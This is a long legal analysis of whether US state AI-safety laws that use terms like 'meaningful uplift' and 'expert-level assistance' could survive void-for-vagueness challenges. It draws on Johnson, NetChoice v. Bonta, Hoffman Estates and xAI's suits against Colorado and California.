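Modern challengers usually rely on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm as a convicted felon, which normally carried up to ten years in prison. The Armed Career Criminal Act raised the minimum to 15 years for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". Its definition of that term ended with a catch-all clause for crimes that present "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The government argued that Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun fell under this clause.

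The Court's precedents required a judge applying the clause to imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and estimate how dangerous it was, without considering what the defendant had actually done. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for six justices, found two uncertainties in this exercise. The first was how to estimate the risk. Scalia saw no reliable way to decide whether, in an ordinary attempted burglary, a homeowner chases the burglar and starts a fight or shouts from a window while the burglar runs away. The second was how much risk made a crime violent, since the clause required a "serious potential risk" without indicating how much that was. He concluded that the two uncertainties together produced more unpredictability than due process allows.

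The government replied that some crimes are plainly dangerous, so the clause had some clear applications. Scalia answered that charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly be unreasonable, yet the Court had struck down the price law in *Cohen Grocery*. In a challenge to the example statute, the state would surely point to a model that leads beginners through every step of making a pathogen, but under *Johnson* that example would not be enough to save the law.

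Scalia also acknowledged that even clear laws produce disagreement over close cases. To him, the most telling sign of the clause's vagueness was that lower courts disagreed about what they were supposed to investigate. Developers disagree about uplift in the same way when one measures a written plan and another measures work in a laboratory.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) extended *Johnson* to a similar clause in immigration law. The government was trying to deport James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident, on the ground that his two burglary convictions were for crimes involving a "substantial risk" of physical force. The Court held the clause void by five votes to four because it had the same two flaws. Deportation is a civil matter, and courts usually tolerate more vagueness in civil laws, as the Court noted in *Hoffman Estates* (1982). Four of the five justices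 nevertheless applied the strict test used for criminal laws, because deportation is a severe penalty. The fifth, Justice Neil Gorsuch, saw no good reason to treat deportation as special when many other civil laws carry equally severe sanctions. No other justice joined that reasoning, but it's the challengers' best reply to a state that defends a vague AI law by arguing that its penalties are only civil.

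The example statute seems to repeat both of the uncertainties in *Johnson*. A developer must decide before release, when there is no actual attacker to examine, so it has to imagine one. The attacker might be a student or a technician, and might give up after one failed experiment or try twenty more times. The developer must then decide whether the help this attacker would get is "meaningful". Under California's SB 53, the developer must also guess whether the attacker's weapon would work and how quickly the authorities would respond, because it has to decide whether there is a material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 casualties. Scalia had criticised this kind of speculation about how an imagined crime would play out.

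Uplift is also defined by comparison with what the person would have achieved without the model, which is hypothetical. *Johnson* quotes a 1914 decision to support the view that a test is less predictable when it concerns "an imaginary condition other than the facts".

The comparison with *Johnson* has a serious weakness, though. The judge in that case had to ignore the real facts and imagine typical ones. Scalia wrote that the Court did not doubt laws that apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did, and *Dimaya* repeated the point. Releasing a model is actual conduct, and experts can test the released model. A judge trying a reckless driver also has to consider pedestrians who might have been in the road, and nobody thinks this makes reckless driving laws void. The baseline in an uplift study is also at least partly real, because the control group shows what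 similar people manage without the model.

A challenger could answer that a control group doesn't settle the question until someone has chosen the participants, the task and the tools they may use. The laboratory and computer trials of February 2026 both had control groups, yet their results suggested opposite conclusions. Judges also know roughly who uses the roads, but very few people have ever tried to make a biological weapon, so there may be no typical case.

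This answer is right about the example statute, but it also shows the limits of the *Johnson* argument. If the legislature named the user, the task and the comparison, most of the first uncertainty would disappear. The law would then apply an imprecise threshold to a real product that experts can test, and the Court accepted laws of that kind in both *Johnson* and *Dimaya*. *Johnson* therefore gives a court some reason to strike down the example statute as written, but little reason to reject a law merely because it uses the word "meaningful".

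### The Ninth Circuit's decision in *NetChoice v. Bonta*

The laws in *Connally*, *Cohen Grocery*, *Johnson* and *Dimaya* carried jail, prison or deportation. State AI laws mostly carry civil penalties, so challengers need a case in which a court found a civil regulation of technology companies too vague. The Ninth Circuit provided one on 12 March 2026 in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, which federal trial courts in California must follow.

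The case concerned the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which the legislature passed unanimously in 2022 to protect children's privacy and safety online. The state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the act took effect. A district judge blocked the whole act in 2023, the Ninth Circuit set aside most of that order, and the judge then blocked the whole act again. In the March decision, a three-judge panel set aside most of the second order too, but left five provisions blocked because they were probably too vague.

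One provision barred a business from using a child's personal information in a way it knew, or had "reason to know", was "materially detrimental" to the child's physical health, mental health or "well-being". Three others restricted profiling and the collection and reuse of data, with exceptions where the business could show a compelling reason that the practice was in the "best interests of children". The last restricted dark patterns, interface designs that manipulate users' choices. Among other things, it barred a business from using one to lead a child into doing something materially detrimental.

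California argued that "materially detrimental" had a plain meaning, and offered examples such as using a child's data to connect the child with a sexual abuser or to recommend tobacco or gambling. Judge Milan Smith, writing for the panel, called these "extreme examples at the margins". Businesses would have more trouble deciding whether lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings qualified, and the act gave no guidance on these. The act also referred to "a child" in the singular, so a company with millions of young users might be liable whenever one of them suffered a harm that a regulator considered material.

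The state defended "best interests" by pointing to family courts, which have long used the phrase in custody disputes. The panel accepted that the standard is clear enough there, because a judge applies it to one child after hearing evidence about that child's life. Under the design code, a company would have to decide in advance whether a practice was in the best interests of every child who might use its service. It would have no such evidence, so the family courts' experience would not help it.

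The state's remaining defence was that a business breaks the law only if it knows or has reason to know of the harm. A scienter requirement like this often cures vagueness. If a law bans selling equipment that the seller should know a buyer will use to make drugs, the seller can tell from the facts whether he is breaking it. But a company might know everything about how its product affected a child's sleep and still not know whether lost sleep was "materially detrimental". The panel thought the scienter requirement did not help because what the company had to know was itself unclear. It rejected the defence of the dark patterns provision for the same reason, even though the act defined "dark pattern".

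The panel was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that NetChoice was likely to win, and California did not meaningfully contest the other requirements for an injunction. The panel also quoted the stricter test for laws that affect speech, which may not apply to the release of a model. Still, the decision shows that a facial vagueness challenge can be comparatively easy to bring. NetChoice lost its main First Amendment challenge because it had not shown the court the full range of situations the act would cover. The panel did not require that showing for the vagueness claims, which it resolved largely by reading the provisions.

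### The same reasoning applied to uplift

The panel's treatment of extreme examples would hurt the state in a case about the example statute. A model that reliably guides a beginner to a working weapon is as clear a case as the sexual abuser, but that example would do little to help a company judge whether the statute covers a model that raises the success rate by 5 points. The statute also repeats the problem of the single child, since it covers uplift to "a person". In Reflection AI's trial, a single participant earned most of the Kimi K3 group's points. A developer looking at the whole group would probably think such a model harmless, while an attorney general could call the same result meaningful uplift because of that one participant.

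Adding a scienter requirement would not cure the vagueness. Suppose the legislature amended the example statute to punish only developers who know or have reason to know that a model gives meaningful uplift. The developer in the invented trial has every relevant fact and still can't tell whether it may release the model. Requiring that the developer know of a particular user's plan to make a weapon would be clearer, because whether the developer knew of the plan is a question of fact. But few developers who release a model to the public would know of such a plan, so the amended law would cover very little.

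SB 53 is in a much better position, mainly because of its casualty figure. The phrase "materially detrimental" caused difficulty in *NetChoice* because it could describe anything from financial exploitation to hurt feelings. SB 53 counts only mass casualties or enormous property damage, so neither a teenager's bad night's sleep nor one user's unusual reaction to a chatbot would trigger it. Both statutes use the word "materially", but in the design code it determined which harms counted, while in SB 53 it determines how closely the model must be connected to a harm that the legislature has already defined.

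The uncertainty about the connection remains, however. California might defend "materially contribute" by pointing to tort law, where juries have long decided whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial cause of an injury. That defence would be reasonable after a disaster, when a developer deciding whether to file an incident report would have one event to examine, with chat logs and perhaps a police investigation, much as a family court considers one child. Before a disaster, the developer has to predict what its model would contribute to an attack by a stranger, and *NetChoice* suggests that a standard developed for individual cases may not transfer to such a prediction. A challenger would therefore have a stronger case against SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk as applied to planning than as applied to incident reports.

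"Expert-level assistance" has the same problem to a lesser degree. Outside reviewers can grade a particular answer, as they did for Amazon, but a developer must judge in advance the answers its model will give to millions of people. The definition doesn't specify whether one expert-level answer among a hundred bad ones is enough. Even so, the casualty requirement would exclude most trivial cases, and SB 53 mostly requires developers to plan and disclose, whereas the blocked provisions in *NetChoice* prohibited conduct. An injunction based on *NetChoice* alone would therefore be surprising against SB 53's definition, but not against the example statute.

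The federal FRONTIER Act contains a standard closer to "best interests." When its outside assessors weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, they would also be making an advance judgment about everyone the model might affect.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

An AI developer has already challenged a state AI law as unconstitutionally vague, although the law did not concern weapons. Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in 2024, would have required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, for example in hiring or lending. On 9 April 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser. Vagueness was the fifth of six constitutional claims in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

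xAI argued that many of the law's terms were vague. The law protected people on the basis of "perceived" characteristics, and xAI asked whose perception counted. It exempted efforts to redress "historical discrimination", and xAI asked how far back that history went. The company also objected that the law did not define "reasonable care" or make clear how "credible" a report of discrimination had to be before a developer must pass it on to the state. Finally, it complained that the attorney general alone could enforce the law and could also write the rules explaining it. xAI argued that these powers, combined with penalties of $20,000 per violation, gave him almost unlimited discretion to pursue his political opponents.

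These objections vary in quality. The question about historical discrimination is fair, because a developer could know all the facts and still not know which history counted. The objection to "reasonable care" is weak, because the phrase has about as settled a common-law meaning as any in American law, and the Court in *Connally* treated such meanings as a reason to uphold a statute. The objection to "substantial factor", the term in the complaint that most resembles "materially contribute", is confused. The law covered systems that were a substantial factor in an important decision, and it defined the term to include any use of AI to generate content that served as a basis for the decision. xAI called this amorphous because it took in virtually all uses of AI. But that would make the definition broad rather than vague, because a developer could usually tell that it applied to them.

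The complaint that the attorney general both writes and enforces the rules is more relevant to uplift. He could adjust the rules to suit his targets, as xAI feared. But he could also publish precise rules before enforcing anything, which would give developers more notice than the statute alone.

On 24 April the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, its first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause by pushing companies to prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. It did not argue that the law was vague. It had a procedural reason to focus on equal protection, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right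 to join equal protection cases that the US Attorney General certifies as important, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

The parties then agreed to pause the case, and a magistrate judge approved the arrangement on 27 April. Colorado may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs before the court rules on a preliminary injunction, or in the 14 days afterwards. The pause also covers any law passed in the same legislative session to replace SB 24-205. The judge approved the pause because it would save time and money and nobody objected, and made no finding about whether the law was vague.

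Colorado did replace the law on 14 May, when Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, and the 2024 act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new statute drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and focuses on notices and consumer rights (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It applies when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about consumers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026), so it still depends on the word "materially", which caused trouble in *NetChoice*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's suit delays it.

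The replacement law may have ended much of the dispute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that supports state regulation, wrote in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that some or all of xAI's claims might now be moot because the legislature had removed many of the provisions they attacked. But the law firm McDermott, in *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, expected both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law as well.

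The April order gave xAI 28 days to request an injunction after "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation that may replace" it. This could mean that the 28 days began when the legislature adopted the replacement, which is how HR Dive reported the order, or that they begin only when the attorney general finishes the rules, which he must do by January. The parties seem to have read it the second way, since the docket showed no injunction request by mid-November.

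xAI has had no more success in getting a ruling on the constitution elsewhere. In September a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's law against AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. As MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports, he found that the company had not shown irreparable harm and left the First Amendment question open. No court has ruled on the merits of the vagueness claim against Colorado, and none has yet decided whether a term such as "expert-level assistance" is void.

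## The case that such terms survive

Courts have upheld many laws whose words are about as loose as "meaningful". A state defending the example statute would probably begin with a 1982 case about a shop that sold drug paraphernalia, because in it the Supreme Court explained why laws that regulate businesses need less clarity than others.

### The lower standard for business regulation

In 1978 the village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, began requiring a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A licence cost $150, sellers had to record each buyer's name and address, and each day of violation carried a fine of $10 to $500. Flipside, a local shop, sold records and novelties as well as pipes, rolling papers and roach clips, which hold the end of a cannabis cigarette. The shop sued before the village had fined it. A federal appeals court struck down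 the ordinance, partly because the court could not tell whether the words covered ordinary pipes, or paper clips sold next to *Rolling Stone* magazine.

In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the amount of vagueness the Constitution tolerates depends on the kind of law. Economic regulation gets a more lenient test because its subject is often narrow and because businesses, which have to plan carefully, can be expected to read the law before they act. A business may also be able to ask the regulator what a rule means. Marshall added that courts tolerate more vagueness when the penalties are civil, and that a scienter requirement can make up for some lack of notice. A law that threatens constitutional rights such as free speech gets a stricter test.

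A large frontier developer fits Marshall's picture of a careful business much better than Flipside did. The companies with the heaviest duties under California's SB 53 have more than $500 million in annual revenue, and they employ lawyers and biosecurity specialists. But the example statute applies to every developer, including a student who modifies an open-weight model and posts the result online. Legal advice also helps only if there is relevant law to find. A lawyer can look up a century of cases on "reasonable care", but no court has decided whether to compare a model with the internet or with its competitors.

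When Flipside's owner asked for guidance, the village attorney cautiously told him to remove the items in one section of the shop "for his protection". The village also let anyone petition for a rule interpreting its ordinances, but Flipside sued without trying this. The example statute names no regulator, so a developer would have nobody to ask. New York's financial services department, which can make regulations under the RAISE Act, could presumably answer such a question.

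The state laws impose civil penalties that are small for these companies. California's maximum of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large developer the law covers. A ban on release could cost a company far more than any fine, because the company would lose the income from a model it has already paid to train. In *Hoffman Estates* the fines were also small, yet the village conceded that its ordinance was "quasi-criminal", and Marshall found the ordinance clear enough even under the stricter test for criminal laws. A state defending a ban would be wise to prepare for that test.

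Scienter is more complicated because it takes several forms. The village's phrase "marketed for use" depended on the retailer's own intentions, which a retailer knows. Flipside had displayed pipes and coloured rolling papers next to books and a magazine about drugs, so it could hardly claim not to know that the ordinance applied. Few AI developers market a model as a weapons aid, so a law limited to those who do would apply to almost no one. The Ninth Circuit held in *NetChoice v. Bonta* that a "reason to know" requirement does little to cure vagueness when what the company must know is itself unclear.

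A requirement of wilfulness would give the state a stronger defence against a vagueness challenge. If prosecutors had to prove that a developer knew its release was unlawful, the developer with the ambiguous trial would be safe, because it could not tell whether its model crossed the legal threshold. That would answer most of the complaint about notice. But the state could then win few cases, mainly those in which a company's own staff had concluded that a model crossed the threshold, and companies would have a reason not to ask their staff.

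Marshall also thought a facial challenge should succeed only if a law is impermissibly vague in all of its applications. The ordinance clearly covered roach clips, so Flipside lost. The Court weakened this part of the decision in *Johnson*, when it held that a few obvious applications do not save a vague law. Defenders can rely more safely on the rule that a company cannot challenge a law as vague when the law clearly covers the company's own conduct.

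Defenders can also cite Marshall's footnote distinguishing an "imprecise but comprehensible normative standard" from a law that sets no standard at all. He took the distinction from a case about a Cincinnati ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a pavement and annoy passers-by. What annoys one passer-by may not bother the next, so people gathering there could not know what to avoid. "Meaningful uplift" is more objective than that. Everyone agrees that more help makes a violation more likely, and researchers can measure the help, even though they disagree about how. The state could fairly call the term imprecise but comprehensible, though the wages in *Connally* were also measurable and the Court still struck down that law.

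### Matters of degree

A developer whose model raises novices' success rate from 10% to 15% has to guess whether a court would call the increase meaningful. The U.S. Supreme Court answered a similar complaint about vagueness in *Nash v. United States* (1913), in which men in the turpentine trade faced criminal charges under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The Court had recently interpreted the act to forbid only undue restraints of trade, and the defendants objected that nobody could know beforehand which restraints a jury would consider undue.

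Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that people must sometimes guess how the law will apply to them, and he saw no constitutional difficulty in it. He wrote that a man's fate often depends on whether he estimates some matter of degree as the jury later does. In homicide, for example, a dangerous act that kills someone may be murder, manslaughter or no crime, depending on how dangerous it was by common experience in the circumstances known to the person who did it. The state would argue that if the law can execute someone for misjudging a danger, it can also fine a company for misjudging uplift.

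However, the homicide example depends on common experience. Most people have a fair idea how dangerous it is to drop a brick from a roof onto a busy street. Nobody has comparable experience of novices building weapons with a chatbot, and the experts who study this have been surprised by the results of their own trials.

Holmes himself limited *Nash* a year later, in *International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914). Kentucky let companies combine to set prices as long as they did not charge more than the "real value" of their goods, meaning the price in a fair market under normal conditions. To obey, International Harvester had to work out what farmers would have paid for its machines in a market that did not exist. Holmes thought this beyond human ability and ruled for the company. The decision is awkward for defenders of uplift terms because judging uplift also requires working out what the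 user would have achieved without the model.

The state has a good answer, though, because researchers can observe a control group, whereas International Harvester could not observe the Kentucky market without the combination. The answer works only if the law specifies which tools the control group gets, and the example statute doesn't specify them.

### Whether a tested model is real conduct

*Johnson*, the case challengers rely on most, contains a passage that supports upholding such terms. The government had warned that if the violent-felony clause was too vague, dozens of other criminal laws with phrases like "substantial risk" and "unreasonable risk" would be in doubt. Justice Scalia replied that they would not, because nearly all of them concern the risk of what a particular defendant did on a particular occasion. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) objected to applying an imprecise standard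 to "a judge-imagined abstraction", which it distinguished from applying the same standard to real-world facts. Scalia supported the point by quoting Holmes's remark in *Nash* about matters of degree.

Lower courts have used the passage in cases against companies. A federal court in Pennsylvania quoted it in 2023 in *United States v. AmerisourceBergen*, according to Syfert's *Nash v. United States*, a page that collects later citations of *Nash*. In that civil case, the government accused a drug distributor of failing to report suspicious opioid orders. Deciding whether an order is suspicious enough to report is much like deciding whether a model contributed "materially" to a disaster, because in both cases the company has records to examine.

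The justices have disagreed about where to draw the line between real and imagined conduct. In *United States v. Davis* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered another clause about crimes that carry a substantial risk of force, this time in a law on using guns during such crimes. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that *Johnson* did not apply, because the clause increased punishment based on the defendant's current conduct rather than old convictions. The majority read the text as telling judges to imagine the ordinary version of the crime rather than examine what the defendant did, and struck the clause down even though it applied to present conduct.

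A court applying the example statute could examine the model itself, its recorded answers to test questions and, if the developer has run a trial, the participants' plans and laboratory results. The law in *Johnson*, by contrast, required courts to assess an imagined crime.

The attacker is hypothetical until someone tries to build a weapon. Defenders of uplift standards could compare an uplift trial to a crash test, which uses a dummy in place of a person but still reveals something true about a real car. Regulators can order a recall over a defect that has not yet injured anyone, and the law is not vague just because the future victims are unknown.

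The analogy is helpful, but engineers designed their dummies using evidence from real injuries, so they know roughly what a given force does to a human chest. Researchers have no such evidence linking success in a harmless laboratory exercise to success in making a weapon. Testing a model therefore provides real conduct to assess when the question is what the model can do, but what an attacker would do with those abilities remains partly speculative. The example statute depends mainly on abilities, because it prohibits uplift whether or not anyone attacks. California's standard, a "material risk" of more than 50 casualties, involves more speculation because the developer must also estimate how likely an attack is and whether it would work. On this point, though not on most others, the example statute is easier to defend than the enacted law.

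A developer that never tests its model has less evidence about whether it provides uplift, and might argue that it is being judged by an experiment nobody ran. Courts would probably have little sympathy for that argument, because accepting it would reward the company for not testing. Still, the possibility of that argument makes a law requiring tests before release easier to defend than one that only prohibits a result.

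### Similar wording that courts have upheld

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a foreign terrorist organisation, and the definition of support includes "expert advice or assistance". That phrase, which is close to California's "expert-level assistance", survived a vagueness challenge at the Supreme Court in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The plaintiffs included an American human rights group that wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the State Department had designated as a terrorist organisation, how to settle disputes peacefully under international law. They feared prosecution under the law, which carried a maximum sentence of 15 years. The Ninth Circuit had held that some of the law's terms, including part of "expert advice or assistance", were too vague.

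The Supreme Court disagreed. Congress had defined expert advice as advice derived from "scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge", and Chief Justice John Roberts thought any reasonable person would see that teaching a group to petition the United Nations draws on specialised knowledge. He contrasted such terms with words like "annoying" and "indecent", which depend on subjective judgments. He also noted that the plaintiffs had described their own plans as training and expert advice throughout the case. Three justices dissented on free speech grounds but agreed that the law was clear enough.

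If California had to defend "expert-level assistance", this would be its best precedent, because the Court accepted similar words in a law with long prison sentences, while SB 53 carries only civil penalties. But the definition in the terrorism law concerns where the advice comes from, so a chemist's bad advice about chemistry would still count, whereas "expert-level" concerns how good the help is. A court could make the California phrase clearer by reading it in the federal way, but then it would include any answer based on technical knowledge, and a chatbot gives millions of those every day. Marshall remarked in *Hoffman Estates* that if a court read the village's ordinance to cover all pipes, a seller of corncob pipes could not complain that it was vague. The California phrase would likewise be clear if read that broadly, but only the casualty requirement would keep the law's scope reasonable.

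The terrorism law also had two safeguards against vagueness that most uplift terms lack. The defendant had to know it was helping a designated group or one that engaged in terrorism, and the government publishes a list of designated groups. A developer has no list of people seeking to make biological weapons and would rarely know it had helped one.

Export controls are a closer comparison for AI models, since they also cover products with both civilian and military uses. In *United States v. Wu* (2013), two people convicted of sending electronic parts to China without the necessary licences appealed to the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston. Some of the parts were phase shifters, which have uses in radar. The regulations covered components "specifically designed" for certain military equipment, and the defendants argued that exporters could not tell which components those were.

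The court rejected the vagueness argument because the law punished only wilful violations and an exporter in doubt could ask the State Department to classify a product before shipping it. But it threw out the convictions over the phase shifters because the trial judge had told the jurors to accept the State Department's view, formed after the shipments, that the parts were on the control list. The jury should have decided that question. Under the ruling, an agency cannot conclusively decide after the event what a loose phrase covers.

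"Specifically designed" directs a court to a product's history, which engineers' documents can prove. Uplift concerns a product's effects, whatever its designers intended, and is a matter of degree in a way that design purpose mostly is not. *Wu* is therefore little help in deciding whether "meaningful" is clear enough. It offers better support for relying on the provisions around the term. A state could cite *Wu* with some confidence if the example statute punished only wilful violations and let developers ask an agency about a model before releasing it, but the statute as written does neither.

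### The ruling in *X.AI v. Bonta*

xAI has been losing the closest case so far involving an AI developer, which concerns California's AB 2013. The law, signed in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI systems available in the state to post "a high-level summary" of the data they used. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted material, and when the developer collected them. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models released since 2022. It exempts some systems for security, aviation and defence.

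Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, pointed out that the law does not specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, and that the state attorney general had issued no guidance. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries anyway, which suggests that the phrase is usable, although it doesn't prove that either summary is detailed enough.

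xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on 29 December 2025 and posted a short summary of its own the next day. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in January, it made three constitutional claims. It argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak, and was too vague. On vagueness, xAI objected that the law did not define "dataset" or "data point", so a data point might be a whole category of web pages or a single byte. It said it could not know whether its summary should run to "100 words or 100 pages". Because the summary had to include the twelve topics but was "not limited to" them, xAI feared that the state could always demand more. And it asked whether the law covered only the data used to train a model or the larger body of data used in developing it.

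On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court for central California refused to block the state's AI training data law. He first rejected the state's argument that xAI had no standing to sue. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had disclosed a little and plainly did not want to disclose more, and that the state would not promise not to enforce the law against it. Together, these facts made enforcement a credible threat. A developer that wanted to test an uplift law before being sued could also comply partially and then challenge the law, although partial compliance is harder with a ban on release than with a duty to disclose.

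The trade secrets claim failed at this stage because xAI had described what AI companies generally do with data and had not identified its own secrets. The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal decided that the law probably regulates commercial speech, which gets less protection than other speech, and found that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning but not the likelihood an injunction requires.

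Bernal's reasoning on vagueness, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, is what most helps defenders of uplift terms. He accepted that "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but a precise list of required information followed it. The Ninth Circuit had already held that criteria can be clear enough without any list of factors, so an incomplete list was probably sufficient.

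As for "dataset", Bernal observed that xAI used the word "with ease" throughout its complaint. xAI had offered several possible meanings but had not alleged that the term was ambiguous by industry standards. He left the question about training and development data for later, when there would be evidence of what the legislature intended and how the industry uses the words. He also declined to decide whether the law covered systems licensed from other companies, because xAI had not shown that it had any. He treated the challenge only as an as-applied one, although xAI's motion had also attacked the law on its face.

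A list clarifies a loose term only if it explains the unclear part. The topics in AB 2013 do this by specifying what a developer should put in the summary. California could argue that SB 53 has the same structure, since a list of dangerous conduct follows the loose phrase "catastrophic risk". But that list only identifies which dangers a developer should think about, and leaves "expert-level" and "materially contribute" as unclear as before. A list can also make a term less clear. The clause in *Johnson* followed a list of crimes that included burglary and the use of explosives, and Scalia thought these differed so much in danger that they added to the confusion. The example statute has no list.

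Bernal's remark about "dataset" is less persuasive than it seems, because xAI's difficulty was with counting data points. A company can talk about its datasets without knowing whether a thousand web pages make one data point or a thousand. That uncertainty probably matters little under AB 2013, which accepts general ranges and estimates, but it would matter a great deal under a law that banned models trained on more than a certain number of data points.

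Bernal's request for evidence of industry usage was more reasonable, and a challenger to the example statute would be better able than xAI to provide it. The challenger could show the court company frameworks that measure uplift against different baselines, and researchers who avoid the word for that reason. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A developer with an actual trial that is lawful on one reading of the statute and unlawful on another would avoid that complaint.

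The order is also preliminary and comes from a single trial judge, and Bernal wrote that later evidence might change the result. Eight days later the Ninth Circuit decided *NetChoice*, which binds him. The two rulings are compatible, because xAI had to describe data it already possessed, while the companies in *NetChoice* had to predict what would harm children. So an incident report under SB 53 looks more like xAI's summary, and a ban based on predicted uplift looks more like the provisions the Ninth Circuit blocked.

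### The appeal

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 17 March, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide to the case from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law. Both sides had filed their main briefs by mid-July, and the guide expected a decision later in 2026.

The appeal may produce little on vagueness, because the reported arguments on both sides concern speech. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports that xAI argued in its opening brief that consumers' curiosity is not a good enough reason to compel disclosure, and that Bernal had speculated that the state might find a better one. Bonta replied that the law requires "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*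 (2026). Twenty-eight scholars and civil society groups joined the Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of California, and every heading in its argument also concerns speech.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* argues that a ruling for the company on vagueness would probably threaten other AI laws less than a broad ruling on speech would. That seems right, since a finding that "high-level summary" is unclear would apply to those words, while a new test for compelled speech could apply to almost any disclosure law. A win for California would also be limited, because the Ninth Circuit is reviewing the refusal of an early injunction and could affirm without deciding that the law is clear.

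### Developers' own use of the term

Bernal's point about "dataset" suggests a broader argument that a company which tells the public its model falls below an uplift threshold cannot then tell a court that the threshold is too vague to identify. Developers were using the term in their safety frameworks before any state legislated, and they apply it to real decisions. Reflection AI used it to clear Beam, and Amazon retrained a model after finding that it gave material uplift.

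There is good authority for upholding such terms. In *Connally*, the Court was willing to uphold imprecise words that have a technical meaning in the trade they govern, and in *Humanitarian Law Project*, Roberts counted the plaintiffs' own use of the statute's terms against them. The argument also makes some practical sense. AI companies know more about uplift than any legislator or judge, so it would be odd if they alone could claim not to understand the word.

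AI companies use "uplift" in different senses, as the different baselines of OpenAI and Meta show. Each company has notice of its own meaning but not of the meaning a court would give the term in the example statute, and the legislature might have had a third in mind.

People can also use a word easily without knowing its legal limit. Contractors in Oklahoma in the 1920s presumably talked about the going wage every week, yet the Court found "current rate of per diem wages" too uncertain to enforce. An AI company can likewise use its own threshold without being sure whether a model has crossed it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025, it said it had not determined that the model required them, but could no longer rule this out. That is a sensible basis for adding a layer of filters, but a much less satisfactory one for deciding whether a release is illegal.

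Industry usage does give the term a core meaning, however. Suppose the new model's users in the invented trial had succeeded 60% of the time instead of 15%. That is six times the internet group's rate and more than four times the rate with the existing open-weight model, a gain of at least 46 percentage points on either comparison. It would count as meaningful under any of the thresholds considered for the trial, so a developer with that result would have no hope of winning an as-applied challenge. Disagreements among companies could still help a developer at 15%, but they wouldn't help one at 60%, because all the companies' approaches would lead to the same answer.

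The argument is strongest when a state holds a company to its own published threshold, as California can under SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. It then doesn't matter that other companies define uplift differently. But if courts treat a published threshold as proof that a company understood the law, they will give every company a reason to publish a vaguer or more lenient one. SB 53 does little to prevent this, because it requires large developers to define their thresholds but doesn't specify how exact the definitions must be.

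## Whether releasing a model counts as protected speech

The lenient test that Justice Marshall described in *Hoffman Estates* applies to ordinary business regulation. Courts demand more clarity from a law that restricts speech, so "meaningful uplift" could be clear enough for a product safety rule but too vague for a speech rule. A developer challenging the example statute therefore has reason to argue that releasing a model is speech protected by the First Amendment.

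The Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012) is a leading authority for the stricter test. A federal law bans "indecent" language on the air. Under the Commission's 2001 guidelines, an important factor was whether a broadcast dwelt on or repeated the offending material. Fox then aired two awards shows that included unscripted swearing by a celebrity, and ABC aired a police drama showing an actress's bare buttocks for about seven seconds. In 2004 the Commission decided, in a case about another programme, that a single expletive could be indecent. It applied the new policy to the earlier broadcasts and fined ABC and its affiliates nearly $1.24 million.

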